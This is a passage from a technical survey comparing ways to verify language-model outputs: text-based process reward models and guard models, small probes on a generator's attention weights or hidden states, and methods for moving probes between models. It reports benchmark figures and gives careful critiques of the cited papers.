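| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

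The PRM helped in all twelve tests on standard models. On reasoning models, it hurt in eight of nine tests, though the losses were under five points and some could be noise. In the ninth, on OlympiadBench, it raised the score by 17.5 points. That gain is hard to square with the paper's conclusion that PRMs consistently fail on reasoning models. It is safer to conclude that the PRM doesn't reliably help them.

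To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues trained linear probes on the PRM's hidden states to predict its final score. For standard solutions, the probes explained almost none of the variation in the score at early layers and did well only in the second half of the network. For reasoning traces, they explained over 60 percent at the second layer. Since a model has done little processing by then, the score seems to depend heavily on surface features of the trace.

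They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features out of many, in this case 32,768. At one middle layer, they picked out 50 features that were active mainly on reasoning traces. Forty of these, or 80 percent, responded to formatting such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, and the other ten responded to mathematical content. The 80 percent is a share of the features chosen because they distinguish two kinds of text that already differ in format, not of all the PRM's features. A feature's activity on line breaks also doesn't show that the feature affects the score.

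The results cover one PRM and three reasoning models. Another possible explanation is that a PRM trained to penalise wrong steps would mark down false starts whatever their formatting, even when they are useful because the model learns from them.

Length may add to the difficulty. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that a PRM is more likely to err on longer solutions. For example, suppose a PRM has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, independently of the others. A sound ten-step solution then has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a false alarm, but a sound 200-step solution has only a 13 percent chance. Across 14 subject areas, the best verifiers in the paper's comparison wrote out their reasoning and judged the answer as a whole. These verifiers read only text, so supporters of output-only verifiers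 could adopt them for reasoning models.

### When the right score depends on the generator

For some purposes, even a perfect reading of the text isn't enough. When a PRM learns from completer-based labels, its target is the chance that a partial solution will lead to a right answer, and this depends on which model continues it. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error in two. Let r be the PRM's score for a partial solution, q(A) the chance of success if the completer A continues it, and q(B) the chance if the generator B does. Then

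r − q(B) = [r − q(A)] + [q(A) − q(B)]

Suppose model A would complete a partial solution correctly 80 percent of the time and model B only 50 percent. A process reward model (PRM) trained perfectly on A's completions gives the partial solution a score of 0.8, which is 0.3 too high for B. Better training can reduce the PRM's error for A, but the 0.3 is a difference between the two models that can't be determined from the text of the partial solution. Finished answers avoid this problem because their correctness doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

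Qiao and colleagues observed the effect in models that solve problems with images. Their PRM overestimated a weak 2-billion-parameter generator's chances of success, especially on problems unlike the PRM's training data. To correct this, they train several scoring models and give more weight to the lower scores. If two equally trusted models give 0.9 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.7, but one setting of the method gives about 0.55. This guards against overrating a weak generator, but the correction also uses only the text, so it would lower the scores of a strong generator's partial solutions by the same amount. They also discuss two methods that adjust the scores with a calibration set. If that set has to come from the new generator, each new model again needs some work of its own.

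### Training on a wider range of text

Developers can also try to make verifiers depend less on superficial cues. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that guard models rely on a few telling fragments because their training rewards only the right label. Their guard instead estimates how well each label explains the whole text and picks the better one, so every token affects the result. It had the best average rank on seven safety benchmarks that it had not trained on, ahead of guards built on stronger models. However, doing well on new benchmarks does not establish that the guard would do as well on text from new generators.

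Qwen3Guard offers more direct evidence, because the Qwen team included traces from several reasoning models in its training data. The team then had people label a test set of such traces and answers. On this set, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 83.6, while Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, scored 59.3. This 24-point lead was about twice Qwen3Guard's average lead on the other six English sets of replies. Some of the lead may reflect the Qwen team's own definition of "unsafe", but the wider gap on reasoning traces suggests that the added training data helped.

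A verifier may therefore need retraining when models start to write in a new way, and someone has to label enough of the new text to tell whether it does. One retrained verifier could then serve every model that writes that way, whereas a probe would need training on each model separately.

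## The case for training a small detector on each model

The second position is that a detector doesn't need to be portable if training a replacement takes little compute. As it writes an answer, the generator computes thousands of numbers for every token, and some of them vary with how reliable the answer is. A detector that only has to pick out this variation can be about a thousandth of the generator's size, so its owner can train a new one whenever the generator changes.

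Supporters also expect such a detector to handle unfamiliar subjects better than a text verifier does. A text verifier needs knowledge of geometry to find an error in a proof and of timetables to find one in a travel plan. An internal detector only has to detect the generator's uncertainty, and the signs of it may be much the same in both cases. This works only if the generator is less certain when it is wrong. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) introduce one of these detectors in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* and acknowledge that it can't help with a model trained to spread misinformation, because such a model is confident in its false answers.

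### Uncertainty heads

Shelmanov and colleagues call their detector an uncertainty head. It scores individual claims within a longer answer. In their example, a generator writes that Madonna's awards include 20 Grammys and a Golden Globe. The number of Grammys is wrong, so the head should give that claim a high score and the Golden Globe claim a lower one (0.91 and 0.31 in the paper's illustration). The process has five steps:

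1. A separate language model splits the answer into short claims and records which tokens belong to each.
2. For every token, software collects the attention weights that each attention head in each layer gives to the few tokens just before it, along with the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities. On Mistral 7B, tuning settled on two preceding tokens. With 32 layers of 32 heads, that makes 2,048 attention weights per token.
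3. A small network compresses these numbers into a shorter vector. If the token belongs to the claim being scored, the uncertainty head adds a learned marker to the vector.
4. One or two Transformer layers process the vectors together, so that each can take in information from the others.
5. The uncertainty head averages the vectors of the claim's tokens, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into a score between 0 and 1.

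Training minimises the cross-entropy between the scores and known labels. For one claim, this is

loss = −[v log u + (1 − v) log(1 − u)]

where u is the score and v is 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. For the false Grammy claim, a score of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.09, while a score of 0.31 would give 1.17. Training adjusts the uncertainty head's roughly 10 million parameters to reduce this loss and leaves the generator frozen.

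To get labelled claims, Shelmanov and colleagues asked each generator for biographies of 3,300 fairly famous people. They avoided very easy and very hard subjects so that the biographies would contain a reasonable number of errors. GPT-4o then split each biography into claims and labelled them as supported, unsupported or too general to check. Mistral 7B's biographies yielded 57,671 claims. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o's labels were about 90 percent accurate, or 83 percent in German. They avoided invented false statements because these may differ from the mistakes a generator makes on its own.

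### Attention weights or hidden states

The preprint of the paper compares several sets of signals on held-out biographies, with the detector tuned separately for each set. Attention weights and token probabilities gave a PR-AUC of 64.2%, while hidden states alone gave 58.2%. Surprisingly, adding hidden states to the attention weights and token probabilities lowered the score to 58.9%.

Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a detector learns patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Detectors that used hidden states started to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used only attention could train for ten passes without overfitting. Hidden states carry a lot of information about the subject of the text, so a detector might learn that claims about minor actors, for example, are often false. That pattern is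 little help in judging whether the generator was unsure of a particular claim. Attention weights record how much the generator drew on each preceding token but not what the token meant, so they contain fewer such patterns for a detector to learn.

Few of the attention weights are useful on their own. In Mistral 7B, most heads' weights had almost no correlation with false claims. A few had a moderate correlation, strongest for the weight on the immediately preceding token, and averaging the weights can hide them. Lookback Lens, an earlier method, reduces each head's attention to a single ratio that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. The same small Transformer scored 60.9 using these ratios.

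### Unseen subjects and languages

Shelmanov and colleagues trained an uncertainty head on biographies generated by Mistral 7B and tested it on seven other topics. The table gives PR-AUC for finding false claims. The best untrained method uses token probabilities. The third column is Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on hidden states, trained on the same biographies.

| Subject | Guessing | Best untrained method | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | Uncertainty head |
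|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

Over the seven new subjects, the uncertainty head averaged 0.44, compared with 0.35 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and 0.15 for guessing. Adding training data from the other subjects barely helped, with the largest gain being 0.02, on events. But in all eight tests the generator has to describe something famous, so the new subjects are not very different from the old one.

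Testing a detector in new languages is more demanding. An uncertainty head trained on Gemma 2 9B's English biographies scored 0.46 in English, 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German. The Russian score is higher than the English one only because 34 percent of the Russian claims were false, against 13 percent of the English ones. In Russian, Chinese and German, the uncertainty head beat the best untrained method by 9 to 13 points, though Lookback Lens matched the head in Russian.

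### ReProbe: from claims to reasoning steps

In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) adapted uncertainty heads to score the steps of a solution instead of factual claims. The detector still read attention weights and token scores. In the final paper (2026), they renamed it ReProbe and added a version that reads hidden states.

The probe's design resembles that of an uncertainty head. A linear layer compresses each token's signals to 512 numbers, one Transformer layer processes the tokens of a step together, and a classifier scores their average. The probe needs no claim marker because it handles one step at a time. In the example of Tina's sodas, it would read the signals from the generator as it wrote "5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25" and estimate the chance that this step is correct.

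Ni and colleagues state that all their probes have fewer than 10 million parameters. This is plausible for the attention probe, where compressing 5,760 attention weights to 512 numbers takes about 3 million parameters. But Qwen3-8B's hidden states contain 147,456 numbers per token across 36 layers, and compressing them directly to 512 would take about 75 million parameters. The hidden-state probe must therefore either reduce its input first or be larger than stated.

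The Transformer layer makes ReProbe considerably more accurate on average. When Ni and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which scored each token with a plain weighted sum, the average PR-AUC over eight test sets fell from 0.582 to 0.458. On calendar planning, it fell from 0.789 to 0.367, which is worse than guessing. The linear probe did very slightly better on the two sets of general questions.

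They also measured which token most affected the score in each step. It was the last token in about 40 percent of steps and a full stop in about 27 percent. The generator's confidence in a step may be easiest to read once the step is complete.

### Labels from a stronger model or from the generator itself

For training, Ni and colleagues had the generator write three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems from PRM800K. This gave about 32,000 solutions, whereas the strongest PRM was trained on 860,000. In one version, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then judged every step, and in another the generator itself, Qwen3-8B, did so.

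Qwen3-8B can mark its own work without circularity because, as the judge, it receives a reference solution that it did not have when it solved the problem. Given the correct total, it can often recognise a wrong one. The probe then learns which internal signals accompanied the wrong total when Qwen3-8B first wrote it.

Ni and colleagues describe this as training without human labels or verifiable final answers. No person has to label the steps, but the claim about final answers is doubtful because the judge's instructions include a ground-truth solution. A developer would still need problems with known solutions.

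Probes perform better when their training problems are more varied. Those trained on 2,000 very different problems averaged 0.507, compared with 0.461 for those trained on 2,000 similar ones. When new problems are scarce, sampling more solutions to the same problems also raises accuracy.

### Finding wrong steps

Ni and colleagues tested the probes on three sets of maths problems, three planning tasks (trips, meetings and calendars) and two sets of general questions, StrategyQA and ScienceQA. DeepSeek-R1, which was given the reference answers, produced the test labels. Its labels matched human labels on 95 percent of 17,067 steps from PRM800K and on 87 to 99 percent of steps in smaller samples from the other tasks.

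The table gives PR-AUC for finding wrong steps by Qwen3-8B, averaged within each group.

| Detector | Maths | Planning | General questions | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.129 | 0.533 | 0.121 | 0.278 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.322 | 0.555 | 0.454 | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.738 | 0.382 | 0.565 |
| Attention probe, own labels | 0.461 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.559 |
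| Hidden-state probe, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.800 | 0.397 | 0.582 |
| Hidden-state probe, own labels | 0.498 | 0.801 | 0.467 | 0.604 |

On each of the three maths sets, at least one PRM beat every probe, though the best probe was close behind on average. On planning, every probe beat every PRM. On general questions, only the hidden-state probe with the generator's own labels beat the best PRM, and it did so narrowly.

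Ni and colleagues report that the probes match or exceed PRMs up to 810 times larger. That ratio is for the PRMs with 8 billion parameters. The strongest PRMs have about 7 billion and are roughly 750 times larger than the probes, which makes little practical difference. It matters more that all the PRMs were trained on maths. They were no better prepared for planning than the probes were, but a text verifier trained on planning might have done better.

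Ni and colleagues used 200 samples from GSM8K, StrategyQA and ScienceQA to help decide which version of each probe to keep, so the general questions were also not entirely new to the probes. The planning tasks are a cleaner test of whether a probe trained on maths works elsewhere, because they were not used to make that choice.

Results with other generators are less favourable. For Phi-4, Ni and colleagues trained only an attention probe, with labels from Qwen3-8B. It averaged 0.448 over the eight sets, while the best PRM averaged 0.474. The two were almost level on planning, where the probe had a clear advantage with Qwen3-8B. The paper does not test a hidden-state probe on Phi-4, so the weaker attention features or the Qwen3-8B labels may be the cause.

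The tests also covered two reasoning models, whose traces have no marked steps, so each sentence counted as a step. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, labelled the sentences. On Qwen3-1.7B, a hidden-state probe scored 0.447 and the best process reward model (PRM) 0.427, and the probe also led in maths. On Qwen3-32B, the best PRM led by 0.613 to 0.585. The probe was ahead on planning there but far behind on GSM8K, where it scored 0.535 and the PRM 0.930. The training traces stopped at 1,024 tokens, which may have made the probe less suited to longer reasoning.

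### Why hidden states did better the second time

Hidden states were the weakest signal for uncertainty heads but the strongest for ReProbe. In ReProbe, hidden states scored 0.604 with the generator's own labels, compared with 0.559 for attention weights and token scores. With DeepSeek-R1's labels, the scores were 0.582 and 0.551. No experiment isolates the cause of the disagreement between the two projects, but they differ in several ways that could explain it.

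The simplest is the amount of training data. An uncertainty head for Mistral 7B was trained on 57,671 claims from 3,300 biographies. A ReProbe was trained on about 32,000 solutions. If each solution had around six steps, the average for Qwen3-8B on MATH, that would be nearly 200,000 labelled steps. Overfitting was the main objection to using hidden states, and more examples make it harder for a detector to rely on peculiarities of the training set.

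The tasks also differ. Whether a claim in a biography is true depends heavily on the person it describes, so a detector can do well in training by identifying that person from the hidden states, without learning anything general. A maths step is often wrong for reasons that recur across problems, such as an arithmetic slip, so information about the step's content may help the detector more than it misleads it.

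The way Ni and colleagues selected probes also favoured hidden states. They tested versions saved during training partly on tasks outside the training data, so they could discard any that had begun to overfit. Shelmanov and colleagues tuned only on biographies. These explanations are compatible, and all suggest that someone with a few thousand labelled answers should start with attention weights, and someone with tens of thousands should try hidden states first.

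Hidden states are also more practical to use than attention weights. Fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, so a developer who wants them has to use a slower implementation. Training a hidden-state probe took about 4 GPU-hours, compared with about 32 for an attention probe.

### Choosing among whole answers

A detector that is better at finding wrong steps should also choose better answers in best-of-N. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write ten answers to each maths problem and each general question, and five to each planning problem. Each detector scored every step and chose the answer whose lowest step score was highest. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

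| Method | Maths | Planning | General questions | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 87.4 | 12.4 | 89.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 89.2 | 13.1 | 92.5 | 61.5 |
| Hidden-state probe, own labels | 89.7 | 15.0 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Attention probe, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 89.0 | 16.7 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| Token probability, no training | 88.2 | 19.0 | 90.1 | 62.7 |

The probes again lead the PRMs most clearly on planning, but only by a few points. At least one sample was correct for nearly 38 percent of the planning problems, so every method missed most of the improvement possible from picking the correct sample. In maths, the best probe and the best PRM (Universal-PRM, not shown) tied at 89.7. Hidden states also no longer outperformed attention weights.

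The last row of the table, taken from the earlier version of the paper, is for a method that uses the probabilities the generator assigned to its own tokens. The method requires no labels or training, yet it did as well as the best probe overall. Ni and colleagues left it out of the corresponding table in the final paper because it was poor at finding wrong steps, where its average of 0.326 was little better than guessing.

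Token probability may have done well on planning because it favors short answers. In the earlier version, choosing the answer with the fewest steps solved 23.4 percent of the trip-planning problems, while no trained detector solved more than 17.2 percent. On general questions, the trained probes beat token probability by about two or three points.

The final paper does include token probability in its test of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces, where it tied with the probe at 60.6 percent, while the best PRM reached 63.0. With Phi-4, the attention probe raised accuracy on MATH from 90.5 to 95.9 percent but did not improve it on either set of general questions. The evidence that probes find wrong steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose better answers than token probability, which needs no trained detector.

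Step scores can also guide a solution as the generator writes it. In beam search, the generator keeps five partial solutions, writes five continuations of each, and continues with the best five of those 25. On seven of the test sets, the best probe reached 76.6 percent and the better of two PRMs reached 71.6. But the four probes ranged from 70.0 to 76.6, and DeepSeek-R1's labels helped the hidden-state probe while hurting the attention probe. A developer couldn't have predicted the best combination of probe and labels from the step-level results, where the generator's own labels were better for both types of probe.

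### LiLaVe, a simpler design

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, score a whole answer instead of its steps. Their detector, LiLaVe, uses a set of decision trees rather than a neural network. It takes hidden states from five layers at each of the answer's last 16 tokens, estimates from each of these 80 states whether the final answer is right, and averages the estimates.

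The labels are simpler too. A program compares the generator's final answer with the known one and gives every hidden state from that solution the same label. In the question about Tina's sodas, all 80 hidden states from a solution ending in 11 would get the label "wrong". No language model has to judge the steps, but the method only suits questions whose answers a program can check.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained the detector LiLaVe on 5,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers per benchmark and compared it with two text verifiers, each trained on more than 250,000 solutions. Over five sets of maths problems, LiLaVe's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 and the better text verifier's from 0.75 to 0.90. LiLaVe scored higher on some sets and the text verifier on others. LiLaVe was trained on problems closely resembling the test problems, so the comparison is better evidence that it needs few examples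 than that it would handle new tasks well.

Despite its high AUROC, LiLaVe was less accurate at best-of-N than a plain majority vote when the number of samples was larger. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that it gave high scores to some wrong answers, the usual risk with a larger N. Another possible reason is that its scores partly reflect the difficulty of the question. LiLaVe predicted success better than chance even from the first token of an answer, before the generator had made any mistake. At that point it can only be responding to something like difficulty. This response raises AUROC, which compares answers to different questions, but doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same question.

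A detector's estimate of difficulty can help decide when to spend more compute. Piotrowski and colleagues had the generator answer once and took a majority vote only if LiLaVe's score was low. For small and moderate budgets, this was more accurate than voting on every question. They also used the score to decide when to ask the generator to correct itself. Asking only after a low score raised accuracy, substantially on two of the four sets, whereas asking every time lowered it by 15 to 30 points because the generator changed many right answers to wrong ones.

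### What each new generator requires

Anyone who adopts a new generator has to sample answers from it, label them, train the detector and check the result. The published figures on the resources this requires are for generators with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| | Uncertainty head | ReProbe | LiLaVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to sample | 3,300 biographies | about 32,000 solutions | 5,000 solutions per benchmark |
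| Source of labels | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 or the generator | a program that checks final answers |
| Labelling bill | about $100 | over $2,000 with DeepSeek-R1 | no fee for a judge |
| Training | about 150 GPU-hours, including tuning | about 4 GPU-hours (hidden states) or 32 (attention) | not comparable, as it uses decision trees |

The largest set of training labels for one uncertainty head cost $100. Shelmanov and colleagues spent about $4,000 on language-model services over the whole project, which covered several generators and many test sets.

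The cost of ReProbe is less certain because Ni and colleagues give two figures for what appears to be the same work. In describing training, they say the labels cost about $200 per model, but in discussing limitations, they say that labelling 32,000 solutions with DeepSeek-R1 cost more than $2,000. The higher figure is safer for planning because the earlier version of the paper also gives it. Having the generator label its own solutions avoids this fee but takes time on the developer's own GPUs. For Qwen3-8B, training on these self-generated labels also made the detector better at finding wrong steps.

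Testing the trained detector adds to the cost. Ni and colleagues spent about $300 on labels for their eight test sets, and they labelled 1,000 steps by hand to check that DeepSeek-R1 judged reliably. A detector that triggers an action also needs a cut-off. In Piotrowski and colleagues' tests of self-correction, the best cut-off ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the type of problem, so a developer can't reuse a cut-off from another task.

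A probe for a second generator can reuse the problems, the judge's instructions and the training code, and perhaps the settings, since Ni and colleagues used the same ones for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. It needs new answers and labels, because it must learn from the new generator's own mistakes. Even at these prices, the cost of labelling again can matter. In the earlier version of their paper, Ni and colleagues say they did without DeepSeek-R1's labels for Phi-4 because of their budget.

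## The case for carrying internal detectors between models

The third position is that mismatched hidden states are a translation problem. If two models arrange information in the same pattern, anyone who can match their coordinates can train a detector on one model and use it on the other, without labels from the second.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that capable models converge on a common arrangement. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity from alignment. Two sets of hidden states are similar if texts that are neighbours in one are also neighbours in the other. They are aligned if they also store the shared information along the same directions, so that a probe fitted to one works on the other. Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages with the same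 abstract grammar but different surface rules. Even separate networks, each trained on one language, arranged translated sentences similarly in their middle layers. Alignment appeared only when a network was trained on both languages and its training data included enough sentences that mixed them.

The hidden states of two separately trained language models are probably similar in structure but not aligned with each other, which would explain why an unmodified probe fails when moved between Llama and Mistral. The methods below try to exploit this similarity. Doshi and colleagues caution that the evidence for it comes mainly from measures of local neighbourhoods, and that measures comparing whole sets of hidden states at once give it only limited support.

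### Distances to shared anchors

One way to avoid coordinates is to describe each hidden state by its distances to a fixed set of texts, called anchors. This is a relative representation. Bakker and Louizos measure distance by the angle between two vectors:

s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

With k anchors, every hidden state becomes a list of k angles, regardless of the model's width. A rotation preserves dot products and lengths, so it doesn't change the angles.

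In the earlier toy example, model B's hidden states are model A's rotated by 90 degrees. Two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A are therefore at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in model B. In both models, the wrong step is 27 degrees from the first anchor and 63 degrees from the second, while the right step is 153 degrees from the first and 63 degrees from the second. A probe that flags steps at a small angle to the first anchor therefore works on either model.

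Bakker and Louizos also remove the choice of layer. They join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector,

g(x) = [h(0), h(1), …, h(L−1)]

and measure angles between these vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, g(x) has 131,072 numbers, but the probe still receives only k angles. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so layers with longer hidden states count for more.

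To move a probe, they run the same anchors through both models, train a logistic regression on the source model's labelled angles, and apply it unchanged to the target model's angles. They took the anchors from each dataset's training questions, 300 for trivia and maths and 600 for safety. Each target had several possible source models. They report the average over all of them and the result for the one whose probe did best on the other source models' validation data. Neither result uses labels from the target.

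The table gives AUROC on a percentage scale. The trivia probes predict which of two options is correct. The safety probes predict whether a guard model will label the generator's answer unsafe. The MATH probe predicts from the first 128 tokens whether the finished solution will be correct.

| Task | Native probe on hidden states | Native probe on angles | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
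|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| SciQ | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 89.4 | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| MATH | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

On MMLU and SciQ, moving the probe barely reduces its performance. On MATH, a probe transferred from a well-chosen source matches a native hidden-state probe that needed 2,000 labelled solutions, though a native probe on angles does better than both. The safety probes lose more performance, and more still when the false-alarm rate is fixed. The BeaverTails figure of 86.4 has a standard error of 4.6 points.

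The poor TruthfulQA result comes mostly from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 46.4 on it, slightly worse than guessing, although its native probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56 percent of these two-option questions correctly. Across all combinations of target model and trivia dataset, transfer improved with the target's accuracy (rank correlation 0.98). A likely reason is that a transferred probe detects which option the model favours, which is weak evidence of the truth when the model doesn't know the answer. A native probe can learn other cues from its labels. However, a user needs labels to find out how accurate the target is.

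Model size has a similar effect. On a larger set of MMLU questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 94.8 when applied to one with 70 billion, compared with 96.0 for the larger model's own probe. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one scored 50.5, compared with 68.2 for the smaller model's own probe. A developer could therefore do the labelling and testing on a small, cheap model and then move the probe to a larger one, at least for questions like these.

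Bakker and Louizos then tried three models from families outside the original pool. On trivia, transfer averaged between 90.2 and 94.4, as good as within the pool. On Toxic-chat, it ranged from 66.9 for GPT-OSS-20B to 87.6 for OLMo-3-7B. BeaverTails scores fell as low as 57.5, but these models wrote unsafe answers to only 1 to 5 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 200 contains only about two to ten unsafe answers.

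The clearest failure was on MATH, where the probe transferred to GPT-OSS-20B scored 52.4 and a probe trained on that model scored about 78. The information was therefore present, but the transferred probe didn't detect it. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Bakker and Louizos suggest this as a possible cause but can't separate it from other differences in design and training. Results for the same model were excellent on trivia, so success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

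Another experiment supports the claim that models share an arrangement. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and matched the anchors between models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7 percent of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16 percent by chance. Probes that used this mostly wrong matching kept over 90 percent of their original AUROC, presumably because many of the wrong matches paired texts with similar meanings.

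### Rotating the probe

Alpman and Altun instead estimate the rotation between two models and apply it to the probe. Their method, orthogonal Procrustes, starts by running 600 unlabelled sentences from the reading-comprehension set SQuAD through both models. They take the hidden state at the last token, 60 percent of the way through each model, and subtract the model's average. This gives a pair of vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, for each sentence. They then look for the length-preserving matrix R that brings each aᵢ as close as possible to its partner, by minimising

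Σ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|²

Each term expands to |R aᵢ|² + |bᵢ|² − 2 bᵢ · R aᵢ. If R is a rotation, the first two parts are fixed, so the task is to make the sum of the dot products as large as possible. The solution takes three steps:

1. Multiply each pair and add up the results to get the matrix M = Σ bᵢ aᵢᵀ.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, M = U S Vᵀ, which splits M into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either may include a reflection).
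3. Drop the stretch, which leaves R = U Vᵀ.

The new probe is Rw, where w is the old one. In the toy example, suppose four sentences lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model A, and at (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), respectively, in model B. M is then twice the 90-degree rotation matrix. Dropping the factor of two gives R, which turns the old probe (1, 0) into (0, 1), the probe that works on model B.

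If the models differ in width, R is rectangular and matches directions in one space to directions in the other. After centring, 600 sentences span at most 599 directions, and R discards any part of the probe outside them. Alpman and Altun estimate that this reduces the agreement between the moved probe and a native one by 10 to 30 percent.

They tested all 30 ordered pairs of their six models on four main tasks. The table gives median AUROC for the first 12 pairs, and retention for those and the 18 pairs they added later. Retention is the amount by which the transferred probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5, divided by the same amount for the native probe. On TruthfulQA, for example, the transferred probe exceeds 0.5 by 0.32 and the native probe by 0.37, so retention is about 86 percent.

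| What the probe separates | Native | Transferred | Retention, first 12 pairs | Retention, 18 later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe requests and ones that only look unsafe (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard and easy maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True and false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

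On the first three tasks, transferred probes were nearly as good as native ones of the same type, with retention of 94 to 99.5 percent. Both kinds could still make many errors, as a score of 0.78 on maths problems would. The choice of layer also matters, since the transferred TruthfulQA probe scored 0.67 instead of 0.82 when both models were read at half depth.

The moved probe can work without closely matching the native one. On MATH-500, it kept about 95 percent of the native probe's advantage over guessing, although the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.13. That is still around eight times the overlap expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions.

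### Why simple probes and rigid maps transfer better

The results in the table are for mean-shift probes, the simplest kind. Such a probe is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

A standard refinement, the linear discriminant, multiplies this difference by the inverse of Σ, the covariance of the hidden states within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose the classes differ by 1 in a direction with a variance of 10, and by 0.1 in a direction with a variance of 0.01. Mean-shift gives the two directions weights of 1 and 0.1. The discriminant gives them weights of 0.1 and 10, because a small difference stands out where hidden states barely vary.

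A discriminant probe puts most of its weight on directions with low variance, which is sensible within one model. However, Alpman and Altun found that these directions correspond much less well between models than directions with high variance. On TruthfulQA, an almost pure discriminant probe scored 0.85 on its own model and 0.60 after transfer, while a mean-shift probe scored 0.87 and 0.82. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, has a milder form of the same weakness.

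More training data can make transfer worse. With a probe similar to the discriminant, increasing the TruthfulQA training set from 30 to 300 examples raised native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra examples fitted the probe more closely to details specific to the source model. A developer who tunes a probe for accuracy on the source model may therefore pick one that transfers badly.

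Similarly, a map that predicts hidden states more accurately does not necessarily transfer probes better. Alpman and Altun compared a rotation, which is only a crude fit, with more flexible maps, including ridge regression (an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights) and small neural networks. They used each map to predict the source model's hidden states from the target's, then applied the old probe to the result. After fitting on 20,000 sentences, the flexible maps' predictions had an average cosine of 0.77 to 0.81 with the true states, compared with 0.65 for the rotation. Yet probes moved with the flexible maps averaged 0.85 to 0.87 over the four tasks, compared with 0.89 for rotated probes.

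The flexible maps do worse because they are fitted to reproduce ordinary text. In the SQuAD sentences, 97 percent of the variance lies in the strongest quarter of directions, so a map can fit the sentences well while almost ignoring the other directions. But about 40 percent of the native maths probe, measured by squared weight, lies outside that quarter. In a simple case, ridge regression shrinks a direction of strength σ by the factor σ²/(σ² + λ), where λ sets the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction of strength 10 keeps 99 percent of its size and one of strength 0.5 keeps 20 percent, so a probe that relies on both equally would be badly tilted toward the stronger one. In the experiment, ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter of directions about seven times as much as the strongest, whereas a rotation keeps all the directions it covers at their original size.

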